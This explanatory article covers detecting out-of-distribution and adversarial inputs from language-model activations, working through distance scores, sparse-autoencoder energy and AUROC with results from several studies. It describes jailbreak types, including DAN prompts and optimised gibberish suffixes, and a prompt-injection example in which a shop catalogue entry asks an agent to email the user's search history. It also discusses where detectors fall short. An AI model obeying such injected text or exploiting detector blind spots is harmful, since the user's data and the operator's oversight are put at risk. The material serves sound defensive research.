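# Detecting out-of-distribution inputs from a language model's internal activations, and why it can work less well than detecting adversarial inputs

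## What makes an input out-of-distribution or adversarial for a language model?

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection means recognising inputs that differ from the data a model's developers or operators treat as normal. It matters because a model usually responds to such inputs as fluently as to any other. *AP-OOD* (Hofmann, Huber et al., 2026) cites a news summariser trained on BBC articles that, when given CNN articles, often returned the sentence "All images are copyrighted" instead of a summary. A detector that flags such an article beforehand lets the system decline to summarise it or pass it to a person.

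Adversarial detection is the related task of detecting inputs designed to make the model behave wrongly, for instance by giving an answer it would normally refuse to give. Both adversarial and out-of-distribution detection can use the model's internal activations, which are the numbers it computes while processing a text. Studies of attacks often report higher detection scores than studies of ordinary unfamiliar text, but the scores need careful comparison because the studies use different definitions.

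### From text to activations

A language model first splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer revises every token's vector, partly by mixing in information from other tokens. The vectors a layer outputs are called its activations, or hidden states. *At the Edge of Understanding* (Suresh, Stanley and colleagues, 2026) studies Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta with 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each vector. A 20-token question therefore produces 640 vectors, or about 2.6 million numbers, before the model starts its answer.

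Most detectors need something smaller than the vectors of all tokens, so pooling reduces these to one vector for the whole input. One can average the vectors or keep only the last token's, which in a chat model can carry information from everything before it. Older models such as BERT have a special token at the start of the text whose vector is meant to represent the whole input.

Pooling token vectors loses information, which Hofmann and colleagues illustrate with artificial two-token texts whose vectors have two coordinates. A normal text has one token near (1, 1) and one near (−1, −1), while an anomalous text has its tokens near (−1, 1) and (1, −1). Both average to (0, 0), so a detector that receives only averages cannot separate them, even though neither anomalous token is near a normal one. For detectors that read a single token, accuracy can depend on which token they read. Fomin (2026),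 in *When Benchmarks Lie*, trained classifiers on single-token activations from Llama 3.1 8B. On one collection of harmful requests, they were right 43% of the time at the last token of the user's message and 65% at the last token of the formatting that follows it. On a collection of malicious emails, they were right 71% of the time at the end of the message and 29% at the end of the formatting.

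### Three meanings of "in-distribution"

A text x is out-of-distribution (OOD) if p(x) < ε, where p(x) is the probability that the normal source produces x and ε is a small threshold. The definition doesn't specify which source counts as normal, and researchers differ on this. Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Understanding, Detecting, and Separating Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Samples in Text Classification*, give the example of two collections of film reviews, IMDB with long reviews and SST-2 with very short ones. The two are OOD for each other if length counts, but they are the same distribution if only the subject and task count. By convention, Chiang and Lee treat any other dataset as OOD.

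With a large language model there are at least three candidates for the reference data, the examples that a detector treats as normal.

"In-distribution" perhaps most naturally means similar to the pretraining data, which is the text the model first learned from, much of it from the web. This definition is also the hardest to use. Developers often keep the data secret, and Hofmann and colleagues add that training now runs through several phases, so it is unclear which phase should define what is normal. Suresh and colleagues avoided the problem by training a small version of GPT-2 from scratch on simple stories with practically no typos, so typos were almost guaranteed to be out-of-distribution. They then used a sparse autoencoder to break each of the model's activation vectors into a short list of features. When every word had a typo, the autoencoder needed nearly 30% more features. A test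 this clean isn't possible on a model trained on web text, which already contains typos.

Fine-tuning data are the much smaller set of examples a developer uses to adapt a pretrained model to one task. Defining in-distribution by these data is the older research tradition, and it has the advantage that researchers can inspect the data directly. *How Good Are LLMs at Out-of-Distribution Detection?* (Liu, Zhan and colleagues, 2023) takes this approach, using a task's labelled training set to define what is in-distribution. The CNN articles on which the BBC summariser failed were OOD in this sense, even if such articles are common on the web.

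Finally, expected traffic is what the operator of a deployed system thinks its users will send. Shaheen and Mendelson (2026), in *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions*, count a request as in-distribution if it falls within the job of the agent that receives it. Saghir (2026), in *Useful Features, Backward Scores*, states that OOD means different from the deployment reference, not absent from the pretraining data. An operator can quickly change this reference without changing the model.

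Suppose a customer asks a bank's English-language assistant, in Swahili, how to block a lost card. The question is ordinary relative to the model's pretraining data, which very probably included Swahili pages. It is OOD relative to the English dialogues the bank used to fine-tune the model. Whether it is OOD relative to expected traffic depends on the bank's customers. It would be ordinary for a bank with branches in Nairobi and Swahili in its sample of past traffic, but not for a bank with branches only in Leeds.

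*Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025), a survey, warns that a language model's performance can drop abruptly when the input shifts to another language or to specialised jargon. A detector fitted on the Nairobi traffic would not flag the Swahili question, even if the assistant answered it badly. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, points out a similar problem with evaluation. A model may look robust because the benchmark resembles its pretraining data, and still fail when the goals or the form of the interaction change.

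### Near and far, topic and style

Shifts also differ in size. Liu and colleagues call inputs far-OOD when they come from a different domain than the in-distribution texts, such as when a system built for film reviews receives the question "Who was the first American in space?". Near-OOD inputs come from the same domain but belong to a new class, such as when an assistant trained only on requests for bank transfers gets a question about an account balance. Near-OOD inputs are typically harder to detect because the wording and setting barely change.

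Out-of-distribution texts also differ in which features have shifted. Arora, Huang and He (2021), in *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*, divide a text's features into semantic ones, which bear on the label a classifier must assign, and background ones, which do not. If a flight-booking system receives a request for meal vouchers, the shift is semantic because the request is of a new kind. Moving from news prose to tweets is a background shift, mainly in style. For a classifier that sorts reviews into positive and negative, moving from film reviews to book reviews is also a background shift, because the words of praise stay much the same while "book" replaces "movie".

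Whether a shift between films and books is semantic depends on the task. It would be for a classifier that sorts texts by subject, because films and books would have different labels. A general chat assistant has no fixed list of labels, so there is no obvious line between topic and background. Xu and Ding (2024), in *Large Language Models for Anomaly and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, reserve "OOD" for semantic shift and use "anomaly" for changes that leave the classes the same, but many other researchers use the words interchangeably.

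### What attackers change in the text

Adversarial inputs come in several forms, and they disturb the text to very different degrees.

Synonym substitution attacks target classifiers. For example, a program replaces words in a positive review with synonyms, one at a time, until the classifier labels the review negative, though a human reader would still consider it positive. In the attacks that Chiang and Lee examine, fewer than a quarter of the words change.

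Jailbreaks are meant to get around the safety training that leads a chat model to refuse certain requests. Role-play jailbreaks place the request within a story or a persona. The best-known family, the "DAN" prompts (for "do anything now"), adds elaborate framing in otherwise readable prose. An optimised suffix is a string of tokens, often resembling gibberish, added to the end of an unchanged request. A search procedure chooses the tokens using the model's gradients, which indicate how small changes to the input would alter the output.

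In a prompt injection, the attacker can leave the user's request unchanged and place instructions in material that the model processes for the user, such as an email, a web page or the output of a software tool. The attack works because the model does not reliably distinguish its user's instructions from other people's text. Fomin gives an example in which an agent looks up a laptop in a shop's catalogue and the entry contains a request, written in good English, to email the user's search history to somebody.

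Collections of "malicious prompts" usually contain more than these. Fomin's benchmark also includes undisguised harmful requests. Other studies count hateful or toxic comments as OOD because their reference data are polite, although such comments aren't necessarily attacks on the model.

### Two categories that overlap

An attack need not look unusual as text. Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026) argue in *Trust The Typical* that jailbreaks and prompt injections are "by definition" out-of-distribution, because they must deviate from natural language to work. That description fits gibberish suffixes well, but not synonym attacks. Chiang and Lee compared the word frequencies of attacked texts with those of the classifier's training data and found them about as close as those of untouched texts. When the training data consisted of news articles, film reviews sometimes matched it more closely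 than held-out news articles did. Word frequencies are a crude measure, and activations may capture differences they miss.

Whether an input looks unusual also depends on the text around it. In *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models*, Min, Pham and Sun (2026) inserted malicious code into emails and programming questions, then tested whether a detector flagged it. The detector flagged every case in the emails, where code is out of place. In the programming questions, it flagged 43% of cases on Llama 3 8B and 100% on the larger Qwen2.5 14B.

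Many OOD inputs are not adversarial. The Swahili customer's message, a message full of typos and a CNN article are each OOD relative to some reference data, but nobody wrote them to do harm. A DAN prompt is both adversarial and OOD at a bank, but it would be routine traffic at a company that tests models for weaknesses. Neither category contains the other, because "adversarial" describes how an input was made and "out-of-distribution" describes how it relates to a reference. The distinction also matters in practice. Chiang and Lee argue that a classifier should abstain on an OOD text but may be able to undo the changes in an adversarial one and then classify it as usual.

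### Detectors and how researchers score them

A one-class detector learns from reference data alone. Min and colleagues calibrate their detector on 200 clean examples of the traffic an operator expects, and it flags any input that differs enough from these, whatever the cause. A labelled probe is a small classifier that learns from examples of both normal and unwanted inputs. Fomin's probes apply logistic regression, a standard method for separating two groups, to the activations of about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious.

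Some detectors are partly supervised. Hofmann and colleagues' method can add a limited number of auxiliary outliers to the reference data, and Saghir points out that a method is partly supervised even if it uses labelled examples only to decide whether high or low scores count as anomalous.

Both kinds of detector give each input a score. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the usual measure of how well those scores separate anomalous inputs from normal ones. It equals the probability that a random anomalous input scores higher than a random normal one, with ties counting as half. For example, if four normal inputs score 2, 3, 5 and 8, and three anomalous inputs score 4, 7 and 9, there are twelve pairs of one anomalous and one normal input. The anomalous input at 4 outscores two normal inputs, the one at 7 outscores three, and the one at 9 outscores all four.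 The anomalous input therefore scores higher in nine of the twelve pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.75. Chance gives 0.5. If the detector had ranked the inputs in the opposite order, the AUROC would be 0.25, and the scores would still carry information, but normal inputs would tend to score higher than anomalous ones.

AUROC depends only on how a detector's scores rank the inputs, but a working detector also needs a threshold. If the detector in the example flags every score above 6, it catches two of the three anomalous inputs (67% recall) but also flags the normal input that scored 8 (a 25% false positive rate). Avoiding all false alarms requires raising the threshold to 8, which lowers recall to 33%. Recall at a fixed false positive rate is therefore more useful to an operator than AUROC. Min and colleagues aim for a false positive rate of 10%. On a service with a million ordinary requests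 a day, that would mean 100,000 false alarms.

The false positive rate at 95% recall, a common metric, can measure opposite errors depending on which class a paper treats as positive. Lang, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on Out-of-Distribution Detection in NLP*, treat normal inputs as positive, so their figure is the share of OOD inputs that the detector misses when it accepts 95% of normal ones. Ganguly and colleagues treat harmful prompts as positive, so theirs is the share of safe prompts that the detector flags when it catches 95% of harmful ones.

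By these measures, detectors often score lower on ordinary shift than on attacks, which is puzzling. Fomin's labelled probe reaches an AUROC of 0.996 on malicious prompts in an ordinary cross-validation test, and the one-class detector of Min and colleagues flags 92–100% of DAN prompts. But when Hofmann and colleagues applied a standard one-class distance score to a summariser trained on BBC news, its AUROC was 0.69 for articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. Across eight shifts in a translation task, its AUROC averaged 0.71.

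These figures are not a controlled comparison, because Fomin's probe was trained on labelled attacks while the distance score used no anomalies at all. On datasets missing from its training, the same probe drops to 0.912. Liu and colleagues report AUROCs of about 0.99 and above for far shifts, using distance scores on LLaMA models without labelled anomalies. The gap may come partly from the attacks themselves and partly from the reference data, the labels and the tests.

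## How do activations become a score of unfamiliarity?

Detectors that use activations to flag unfamiliar inputs mostly follow the same steps. The designer chooses reference data, a layer and which tokens to read, pools the activations at those tokens into one vector per input, and fits a description of the reference vectors. The detector then scores each new input by how badly its vector fits that description, and flags the input if the score passes a threshold.

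In *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*, Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022) applied these steps to the BBC summariser that produced a copyright notice when given CNN articles. They took 10,000 articles from its training set as reference data and passed each through the encoder, the half of the model that reads the input. They averaged the token vectors from the encoder's final layer to get one vector per article, though averaging can hide differences between tokens. They then computed the mean and spread of the 10,000 vectors and scored each new article by how far its vector was from the mean, relative to the spread.

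The choice of tokens can matter a lot. For articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, this distance had an AUROC of 0.651 when computed on the article's tokens and 0.944 when computed on the tokens of the summary the model wrote. But a detector that uses the summary's tokens can act only after the model has written the summary.

Setting the threshold requires no unfamiliar examples. Darrin, Staerman and colleagues (2024), in *Unsupervised Layer-Wise Score Aggregation for Textual OOD Detection*, follow the usual rule of setting the threshold so that 95% of the reference examples are accepted, and flagging any input that scores above it. This wrongly flags about one ordinary input in twenty.

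### Distance in units of spread

The standard score is the Mahalanobis distance. Let μ be the mean of the reference vectors and C their covariance matrix, which records how much each coordinate varies and how much each pair of coordinates varies together. The squared distance of a vector v is

M(v) = (v − μ)ᵀ C⁻¹ (v − μ).

Multiplying by the inverse matrix C⁻¹ divides the squared deviation along each direction by the variance of the reference data along that direction.

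Suppose the vectors have only two coordinates, with mean (0, 0), variances 4 and 0.25, and no correlation. The point (3, 0) then has a squared distance of 9/4 = 2.25, so its distance is 1.5. The point (0, 1.5) has a squared distance of 2.25/0.25 = 9, so its distance is 3. The second point has the larger distance, even though it is half as far from the mean in ordinary distance, because reference vectors often lie 3 from the mean along the first coordinate but almost never lie 1.5 from it along the second. Many papers report the squared distance, which ranks inputs in the same order.

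If the reference data have class labels, such as the types of request that a bank's assistant handles, a single mean may fall between the classes where no real request lies. The usual remedy gives each class k its own mean μₖ but keeps one covariance matrix for all of them. To compute it, one averages (v − μₖ)(v − μₖ)ᵀ over every reference example, always using the mean of the example's own class. The score of a new input is its distance to the nearest class mean:

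score(v) = minₖ (v − μₖ)ᵀ C⁻¹ (v − μₖ).

Sharing the matrix means that examples from every class help estimate the spread of classes with few examples. But it also relies on the assumption that all classes spread in the same way, which is a weakness.

### Why the covariance needs regularising

Activation vectors in Llama 3.1 8B have 4,096 numbers, so their covariance matrix has about 8.4 million distinct entries. Two hundred reference examples are too few to determine these entries, because the deviations of 200 vectors from their mean span at most 199 directions. The estimated variance is exactly zero in the other 3,897 or more directions, so the estimated matrix has no inverse.

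Even with enough reference examples to invert the covariance matrix, the inverse can be unreliable. Suppose the true variance along some direction is 0.25 but a small sample happens to give 0.01. An ordinary deviation of 0.5 then adds 0.25/0.01 = 25 to the squared distance instead of 0.25/0.25 = 1. Such errors accumulate over hundreds of directions. With 1,024 reference examples of 512 numbers each, and data that follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution exactly, fresh normal inputs have squared distances about twice as large on average as the examples used for the fit. A threshold set on the fitted examples would therefore flag far too many normal inputs, so the designer should set it on reference examples kept out of the fit.

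Regularisation limits how much small variances inflate the score, most simply by adding a constant to every variance before inverting it. With a constant of 0.1, the deviation above adds 0.25/0.11, or about 2.3, instead of 25. But a very large constant makes the differences in variance negligible and leaves a rescaled version of ordinary distance.

Another option is to discard the directions with the least variance. *ReMaD* (Bolluyt and Comaniciu, 2026) does this for large image models applied to new tasks, where many of the model's features are unused and have variances near zero. It keeps only enough directions to account for 95% or 99% of the total variance. This reduced distance did better on average than both the full Mahalanobis distance and ordinary distance in 22 of 24 comparisons.

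But the discarded directions can help detect unfamiliar inputs. Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz (2025), in *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection*, recomputed the score for several image models using only some of the directions. The number of directions needed ranged from a few to nearly all, depending on the model. For one vision transformer, detection worked best using the low-variance directions, which *ReMaD* would discard. The reference data alone do not show in which directions an unfamiliar input's activations will be unusual.

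### Subtracting a background

Even a well-estimated Mahalanobis distance adds up deviations over every direction, and most of those directions may be unrelated to whether an input is unfamiliar. In *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021) traced failures on near-OOD inputs to this problem. They examined an image classifier trained on 100 kinds of object and tested it on photographs of ten other kinds. The unfamiliar images lay farther out than normal ones along the 120 directions with the most variance, but about as far out along the rest. The remaining directions contributed so much to the total distance that the AUROC was only 0.75.

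Their fix is the relative Mahalanobis distance, which subtracts a second distance from the first:

Rₖ(v) = Mₖ(v) − M₀(v).

Here Mₖ is the squared distance to class k, and M₀ is the squared distance to a single Gaussian fitted to all the reference data, regardless of class. Along directions that do not distinguish the classes, the two fits are nearly the same, so their contributions cancel. The AUROC rose to 0.81. In an artificial dataset where normal and unfamiliar inputs differed along one direction, it rose from 0.83 to 1.

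A summariser has no classes, so the 2022 paper by Ren and colleagues computes M₀ from a background Gaussian fitted to C4, a large collection of English web pages. The BBC articles remain the reference. A negative score then means that an article resembles BBC news more than it resembles the web at large. Subtracting M₀ raised the AUROC of the input score from 0.651 to 0.828 for CNN and Daily Mail articles, but lowered it from 0.511 to 0.389 for legal texts in a translation task. An AUROC below 0.5 means that the score usually ranked the legal texts as more familiar than the in-distribution texts.

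Suppose that, for the two points in the earlier example, the background also has its mean at (0, 0), with variances 9 and 0.25. After the subtraction, the point (3, 0) scores 2.25 − 1 = 1.25. The point (0, 1.5), which was the more anomalous of the two by Mahalanobis distance, scores 9 − 9 = 0 because it is very unusual under both distributions, and equally so. The low score helps if the second coordinate carries only noise, but it may be harmful if the operator wants to catch text that is strange by any standard, such as a gibberish suffix.

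The gain also depends on the model's training. Ren and colleagues (2021) reported that, when BERT was only pretrained, using the relative distance raised the AUROC for detecting requests outside an assistant's range from 0.755 to 0.920. After BERT was fine-tuned on the assistant's normal requests, both the original and relative distances reached about 0.98. They conjecture that fine-tuning removes features irrelevant to the task, so little remains to cancel. A general-purpose chat model is probably closer to the pretrained BERT, since nobody has tuned it to one operator's traffic.

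A background sample also allows a simpler method. In 2022 Ren and colleagues trained a logistic regression to distinguish BBC vectors from web-page vectors and used its output as the score. Its AUROC was 0.997 on the CNN and Daily Mail articles, which were not in its training data. Web pages are only a rough substitute for news from another publisher, but here they probably helped far more than a better description of the BBC articles would have. Unlike a one-class detector, both this classifier and the relative distance use a sample of text from outside the reference.

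### Distance to the nearest examples

Mahalanobis distance describes the reference data as one or more ellipsoidal clouds. Darrin, Piantanida and Colombo (2022), in *Rainproof*, argue that this suits text generation poorly because the vectors form several clusters and there are no class labels to separate them. For example, if a single cloud is fitted to two tight clusters around (−5, 0) and (5, 0), its mean is (0, 0). A vector there gets the lowest possible Mahalanobis score, even though the reference data has no examples there.

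Nearest-neighbour distance avoids the problem because it does not assume that the reference vectors form any particular shape. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (Sun, Ming and colleagues, 2022) scales every vector to length one, measures the ordinary distance from the new vector to each reference vector, and takes the k-th smallest distance as the score. It uses k = 50 with 50,000 reference images. A larger k makes the score less sensitive to a few odd examples in the reference data. Text researchers often use the highest cosine similarity to any reference vector instead. This ranks inputs the same way as nearest-neighbour distance with k = 1, because the squared distance between two vectors of length one is 2 minus twice their cosine.

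The method doesn't need to invert a covariance matrix, but it has to store the reference vectors and search them for every input. Bolluyt and Comaniciu consider this a serious burden for large datasets. Sun and colleagues had already argued that approximate search takes milliseconds even among billions of vectors.

It is not clear which of the two distances is better. Sun and colleagues compared them on the same image classifier, with thresholds that accepted 95% of normal images. Nearest-neighbour distance missed 29% of unfamiliar images on average, and Mahalanobis distance missed 38%. For photographs of house numbers, though, nearest-neighbour distance missed 28% and Mahalanobis distance only 9%. Müller and Hein (2025) later compared the two distances on 44 larger image models in *Mahalanobis++*. Nearest-neighbour distance missed more unfamiliar images on average in that comparison, 48.9%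 against 42.5% for Mahalanobis distance.

### What normalising length changes

Müller and Hein focus on the length of the vectors. In one large image classifier, they found that lengths varied much more, both between and within classes, than they would under a Gaussian with a shared covariance. The Mahalanobis score was closely tied to length, with longer vectors getting higher scores whether or not the image was familiar. Many unfamiliar images produced short vectors and so passed as normal. Plain black images are an extreme case because they barely activate the network.

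They normalise each vector by dividing it by its own length before fitting and scoring, so that only its direction counts. The vectors (3, 0) and (0.3, 0) both become (1, 0). Averaged over the 44 models, the share of unfamiliar images missed fell from 42.5% to 34.9%. The classifier mentioned above had failed 10 of 17 tests with artificial noise images, and after normalisation it failed none. Three models did not benefit, including two from a training recipe that already produced vector lengths close to what a Gaussian predicts.

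Janiak and colleagues vary the strength of normalisation by replacing the vector v with v/‖v‖^β, where ‖v‖ is the length of v. Setting β = 0 leaves the vector unchanged, and β = 1 gives it length one. At β = 0.5, a vector of length 100 shrinks to length 10. A negative β exaggerates differences in length. The best β varied widely between models and kinds of unfamiliar image, and was sometimes negative.

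They also propose a rule for choosing β from reference data alone. It uses the number of directions in which the vectors spread around a typical point, multiplied by how steeply the variances fall from largest to smallest. Across 12 image classifiers, the detector missed an average of 37.2% of unfamiliar images with raw vectors, 36.0% with vectors of length one, and 35.3% with β chosen by this rule. These gains are much smaller than those of Müller and Hein, who tested a wider range of models.

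Both studies used only image models, so we can't assume their figures hold for text. But their results are a reason to check whether a text detector's scores merely reflect vector length.

### Which layer to read

Detectors for images usually use the last layer, and so do many detectors for text. Darrin and colleagues tested this choice on text classifiers from the BERT family, using more than 180 pairs of normal and unfamiliar datasets. Accuracy varied greatly between layers, and the last layer was rarely the best. The best layer also changed with the kind of unfamiliar text. Choosing the layer by testing on unfamiliar examples makes the detector partly supervised.

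Their solution is to compute a score at every layer and treat the list of scores as a new vector. A second detector then judges whether this list is unusual compared with the lists for the reference examples. With cosine similarity as the score at each layer, the best way of combining the scores raised the average AUROC to 0.99, from 0.92 for the last layer alone. It measured how central a point is among the reference points when viewed from many random directions.

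Using all layers can help or hurt, depending on how their scores are combined. With Mahalanobis distance, combining the scores with the same measure of centrality lowered the average AUROC from 0.92 to 0.81, and averaging them lowered it to 0.74. An isolation forest, which measures how easily random splits separate a point from the rest, raised it from 0.92 to 0.94.

These were small models fine-tuned on one task each, and the best layer in a large chat model may be elsewhere. Suresh and colleagues read layer 19 of 32 in Llama 3.1 8B and recommend choosing the layer on held-out validation data. The choice hardly mattered in their small GPT-2. They used each of its eight layers separately to classify stories as clean or full of typos, and every pair of layers had a Cohen's kappa between 0.87 and 0.98, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. But 80% of the words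 in the altered stories had typos, and a shift that large is easy to detect from any layer. Other detectors avoid choosing a layer by scoring how the vector changes from one layer to the next.

### Scoring with a sparse autoencoder

The distances so far compare an input with reference vectors or a summary of them. Suresh and colleagues instead train a second network on familiar activations and measure how much it struggles with new ones. This network, a sparse autoencoder, rewrites an activation vector v as a list of feature strengths a and then tries to rebuild v from the list:

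a = ReLU(Wv + b), v̂ = Da.

W and D are matrices and b is a vector, all learned in training. ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, so a feature is either inactive or has a positive strength. The list is much longer than the vector. The autoencoder for Llama has 65,536 features for vectors of 4,096 numbers, but only a small share of them should be active at once. Training enforces this by minimising

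‖v − v̂‖² + λ Σᵢ aᵢ,

where the first term penalises a poor reconstruction and the second penalises the total strength of the features. The constant λ sets the balance between them.

Suresh and colleagues call their score the energy. It also has two terms:

F(v) = ‖v − v̂‖²/s + Σᵢ aᵢ log((1 − pᵢ)/pᵢ).

The first is the reconstruction error divided by s, the median error on the autoencoder's training data. The second is the sum of the active features' weights, which are larger for rarer features. Here pᵢ is the share of training examples on which feature i is active. With natural logarithms, the weight is about 4.6 for a feature active on 1% of the examples, about 1.4 for one active on 20%, and zero for one active on half. Features active on more than half the examples lower the energy.

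Suppose a token's vector has twice the median error and activates two features, one from the 1% group with strength 3 and one from the 20% group with strength 1. Its energy is 2 + 13.8 + 1.4 = 17.2, and most of that comes from the rare feature.

Both terms should rise on unfamiliar input because the autoencoder learns during training to rebuild common activations from a few active features. An uncommon activation may need more features, or features that rarely occur, which raises the second term. If no combination of features fits, the leftover error raises the first. Suresh and colleagues compare this to the length of a code, since an input that takes many bits to describe is improbable given the training data.

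The feature term may contribute far more to the energy than the error term, although Suresh and colleagues chose the scaling to keep the two comparable. Taken literally, the formula gives the median training vector an error term of 1, while clean stories in the small GPT-2 have an average energy of 527.9, so nearly all of that energy must come from the features.

### A test with known training data

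The cleanest test of the idea uses the small GPT-2 trained on stories with almost no typos. The model has 25 million parameters. It reads one character at a time, which helps because an ordinary tokenizer splits a misspelt word into different pieces, and that alone could change the number of active features. Each typo also kept the word's length, for example by swapping two neighbouring letters or replacing a letter with one from an adjacent key.

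Suresh and colleagues counted the distinct features active at layer 6 over a whole story, using 50 stories and 50 random placements of typos. The count rose almost linearly with the share of misspelt words, and was nearly 30% higher when every word had a typo than when none did.

The energy rose too, from 527.9 on clean stories to 568.7 when half the words had typos. It was also higher for other styles of writing, averaging 558.0 on modern poetry and 600.4 on Shakespeare, so correctly spelt Shakespeare was more unfamiliar to this model than the misspelt stories.

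AUROC measures how well a score separates individual inputs, which averages do not show. When 80% of the words had typos, energy separated altered from clean stories with an AUROC of 0.999, against 0.982 for Mahalanobis distance. At 20%, the figures were 0.815 and 0.762, while the entropy of the model's predictions, a measure of its uncertainty about the next character, reached only 0.573. Energy was somewhat better than Mahalanobis distance in this setting, especially with fewer typos. The two scores were almost uncorrelated at 20% typos (−0.07) but correlated at 80% (0.66), so they seem to respond to different things until the shift is large enough to affect both.

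On the same stories, raising the threshold made the detector accept more clean stories but catch fewer with typos. With the threshold two standard deviations above the clean average, the detector accepted 97.7% of clean stories and caught 99.8% of those with typos in 80% of their words. At three standard deviations, it accepted 99.8% and caught 88.6%.

### Llama 3.1 8B, typos and jailbreaks

Llama 3.1 8B has no comparably clean reference. Suresh and colleagues used an autoencoder that the company Goodfire trained on layer-19 activations from a collection of a million chatbot conversations. An input therefore counts as familiar if it resembles those conversations, regardless of what Llama was trained on.

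On the children's stories, Llama's average energy was 771.8 without typos and 858.9 when 80% of the words had them, a rise of about 11%. The two sets of scores overlapped more than they did in the small model. Suresh and colleagues attribute this to Llama's much larger and more varied pretraining data. Another possible reason is that even the clean stories are unlike chatbot conversations, and so are already somewhat unfamiliar to the autoencoder.

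They also added typos to the questions of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. Typos in just 5% of the words lowered Llama's accuracy from 66.7% to 51.0%, and the number of active features rose as typos became more frequent. The effect was weaker on a version of the exam built to exclude questions the model may have memorised, where typos in 75% of the words lowered accuracy from 53.7% to 46.3% and raised the number of active features by about 10%. Part of that rise may come from the tokenizer, which usually splits a misspelt word into more tokens, giving more features a chance to activate. This explanation doesn't apply to the earlier result from the character-level model, which doesn't group characters into tokens.

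For jailbreaks, Suresh and colleagues ran 9,938 prompts from a public collection through Llama and had another model judge the answers. Llama complied with 4,571 and refused 5,367. The researchers then selected the 100 features at layer 19 that correlated most with success, measured at the last token of each prompt. Successful jailbreaks activated an average of 10.2 of these features, compared with 5.3 for unsuccessful ones. Some difference was bound to appear because the features were chosen for their correlation with success, but successful jailbreaks also activated more features overall.

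A one-class method that used only the number of extra features distinguished successful from unsuccessful jailbreaks with 67.8% accuracy, a modest improvement over the 54% accuracy of labelling every prompt unsuccessful.

Suresh and colleagues conclude that successful jailbreaks are out-of-distribution, but their comparison cannot establish this because both groups consist of jailbreaks. They say they left out harmless prompts because they wanted to know how effective attacks get past a model's defences, and they report no energy scores for either group. The experiment does not test whether all of these prompts can be separated from ordinary requests, which an operator needs to do to stop attacks.

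The extra features may also reflect the coming answer more than the unfamiliarity of the prompt. By the last token, a chat model's activations can already carry information about whether it will refuse. Suresh and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama to move the features of successful jailbreaks towards the average of the refused ones. On 1,988 prompts held out from this training, the share that Llama complied with fell from 46% to 7%, while its MMLU accuracy barely changed. The features are evidently related to whether Llama refuses, but this result fits the coming answer at least as well as unfamiliarity, because a feature that marks a coming refusal would produce the same result even if the prompt were entirely familiar.

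## How well do these scores detect ordinary distribution shift?

Detection depends largely on how varied the reference data are. Simple distances can separate the texts of a single task, such as classifying film reviews, from those of other datasets almost perfectly. But when the reference is a whole pretraining collection, the standard distance averages an AUROC of about 0.68 and tends to score one kind of unfamiliar text as more familiar than the reference texts. Part of this weakness comes from how detectors pool the activations, and a better pooling method removes much of it.

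### One task as the reference

In 2023, Liu and colleagues tested Meta's original LLaMA models, with 7 to 65 billion parameters. They represented each text by the vector of its last token, and scored new texts by their Mahalanobis or cosine distance from the reference vectors. At first they did not train the models on the reference task.

For far shifts, the reference texts were either film reviews or newsgroup posts, and the unfamiliar texts came from datasets built for other tasks, such as sorting questions by type. Both distances had an AUROC of at least 0.99 at every model size. With the threshold set to accept 95% of normal texts, they missed fewer than 1% of unfamiliar ones.

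Near shifts were harder to detect. Liu and colleagues used half of the types of request that a banking assistant might receive as the reference and treated the rest as unfamiliar, then did the same for travel requests. On the 7B model, cosine distance had AUROCs of 0.891 for banking and 0.887 for travel, and missed 59% and 74% of the unfamiliar requests. On the 65B model, the AUROCs were 0.956 and 0.976, and it missed 20% and 8%.

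Fine-tuning improved detection about as much as increasing model size did. After Liu and colleagues trained the 7B model to write the name of each request's type, its AUROCs rose to 0.964 and 0.978. The training made activations for requests of the same type cluster more tightly, which separated these clusters more clearly from unfamiliar requests.

Cosine distance also needs very little data. When Liu and colleagues cut the training and reference data to one example per class, cosine distance still had an AUROC of 0.991 for newsgroup posts and 0.905 for banking requests. The AUROC of Mahalanobis distance fell to 0.5, because one example per class gives no estimate of the spread.

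Differences in text length may inflate the far-shift results. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector*, point out that newsgroup posts are much longer than film reviews. They scored both with the total probability that a language model assigns to a text, which shrinks with every added token. With the posts as the reference, this score had an AUROC of 0.008, so reversing it would give 0.992. On this pair of datasets, a detector that mostly measured length could therefore do as well as one that uses activations. Length is less likely to explain the near-shift results, because both halves of those datasets consist of short requests.

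### Are LLaMA's vectors spread more evenly?

Liu and colleagues attribute the success of cosine distance to the geometry of LLaMA's vectors. They measured the average cosine similarity between the vectors for pairs of texts, which is near 0 if the vectors point evenly in all directions and 1 if they all point the same way. It was between 0.47 and 0.55 for LLaMA 7B and about 0.999 for RoBERTa, an older, much smaller model in the BERT family. When vectors share a large component, their other differences barely affect their cosine similarity. For example, (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine similarity of 0.98, although their second coordinates are opposite.

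The near-shift results fit this explanation. After fine-tuning on banking requests, cosine distance had an AUROC of 0.964 on LLaMA 7B but 0.793 on RoBERTa, which tended to confuse "what are my bills this month" with questions about an account balance. But Mahalanobis distance was also worse on RoBERTa, at 0.821 against 0.958, even though it subtracts the mean and so removes any component that all the vectors share. With newsgroup posts as the reference and no fine-tuning, cosine distance reached 0.998 on both models, so RoBERTa's narrow cone of directions evidently did not prevent those texts from being ranked correctly. The two models also differ in size, training data and training objective, any of which could explain the gap on banking requests.

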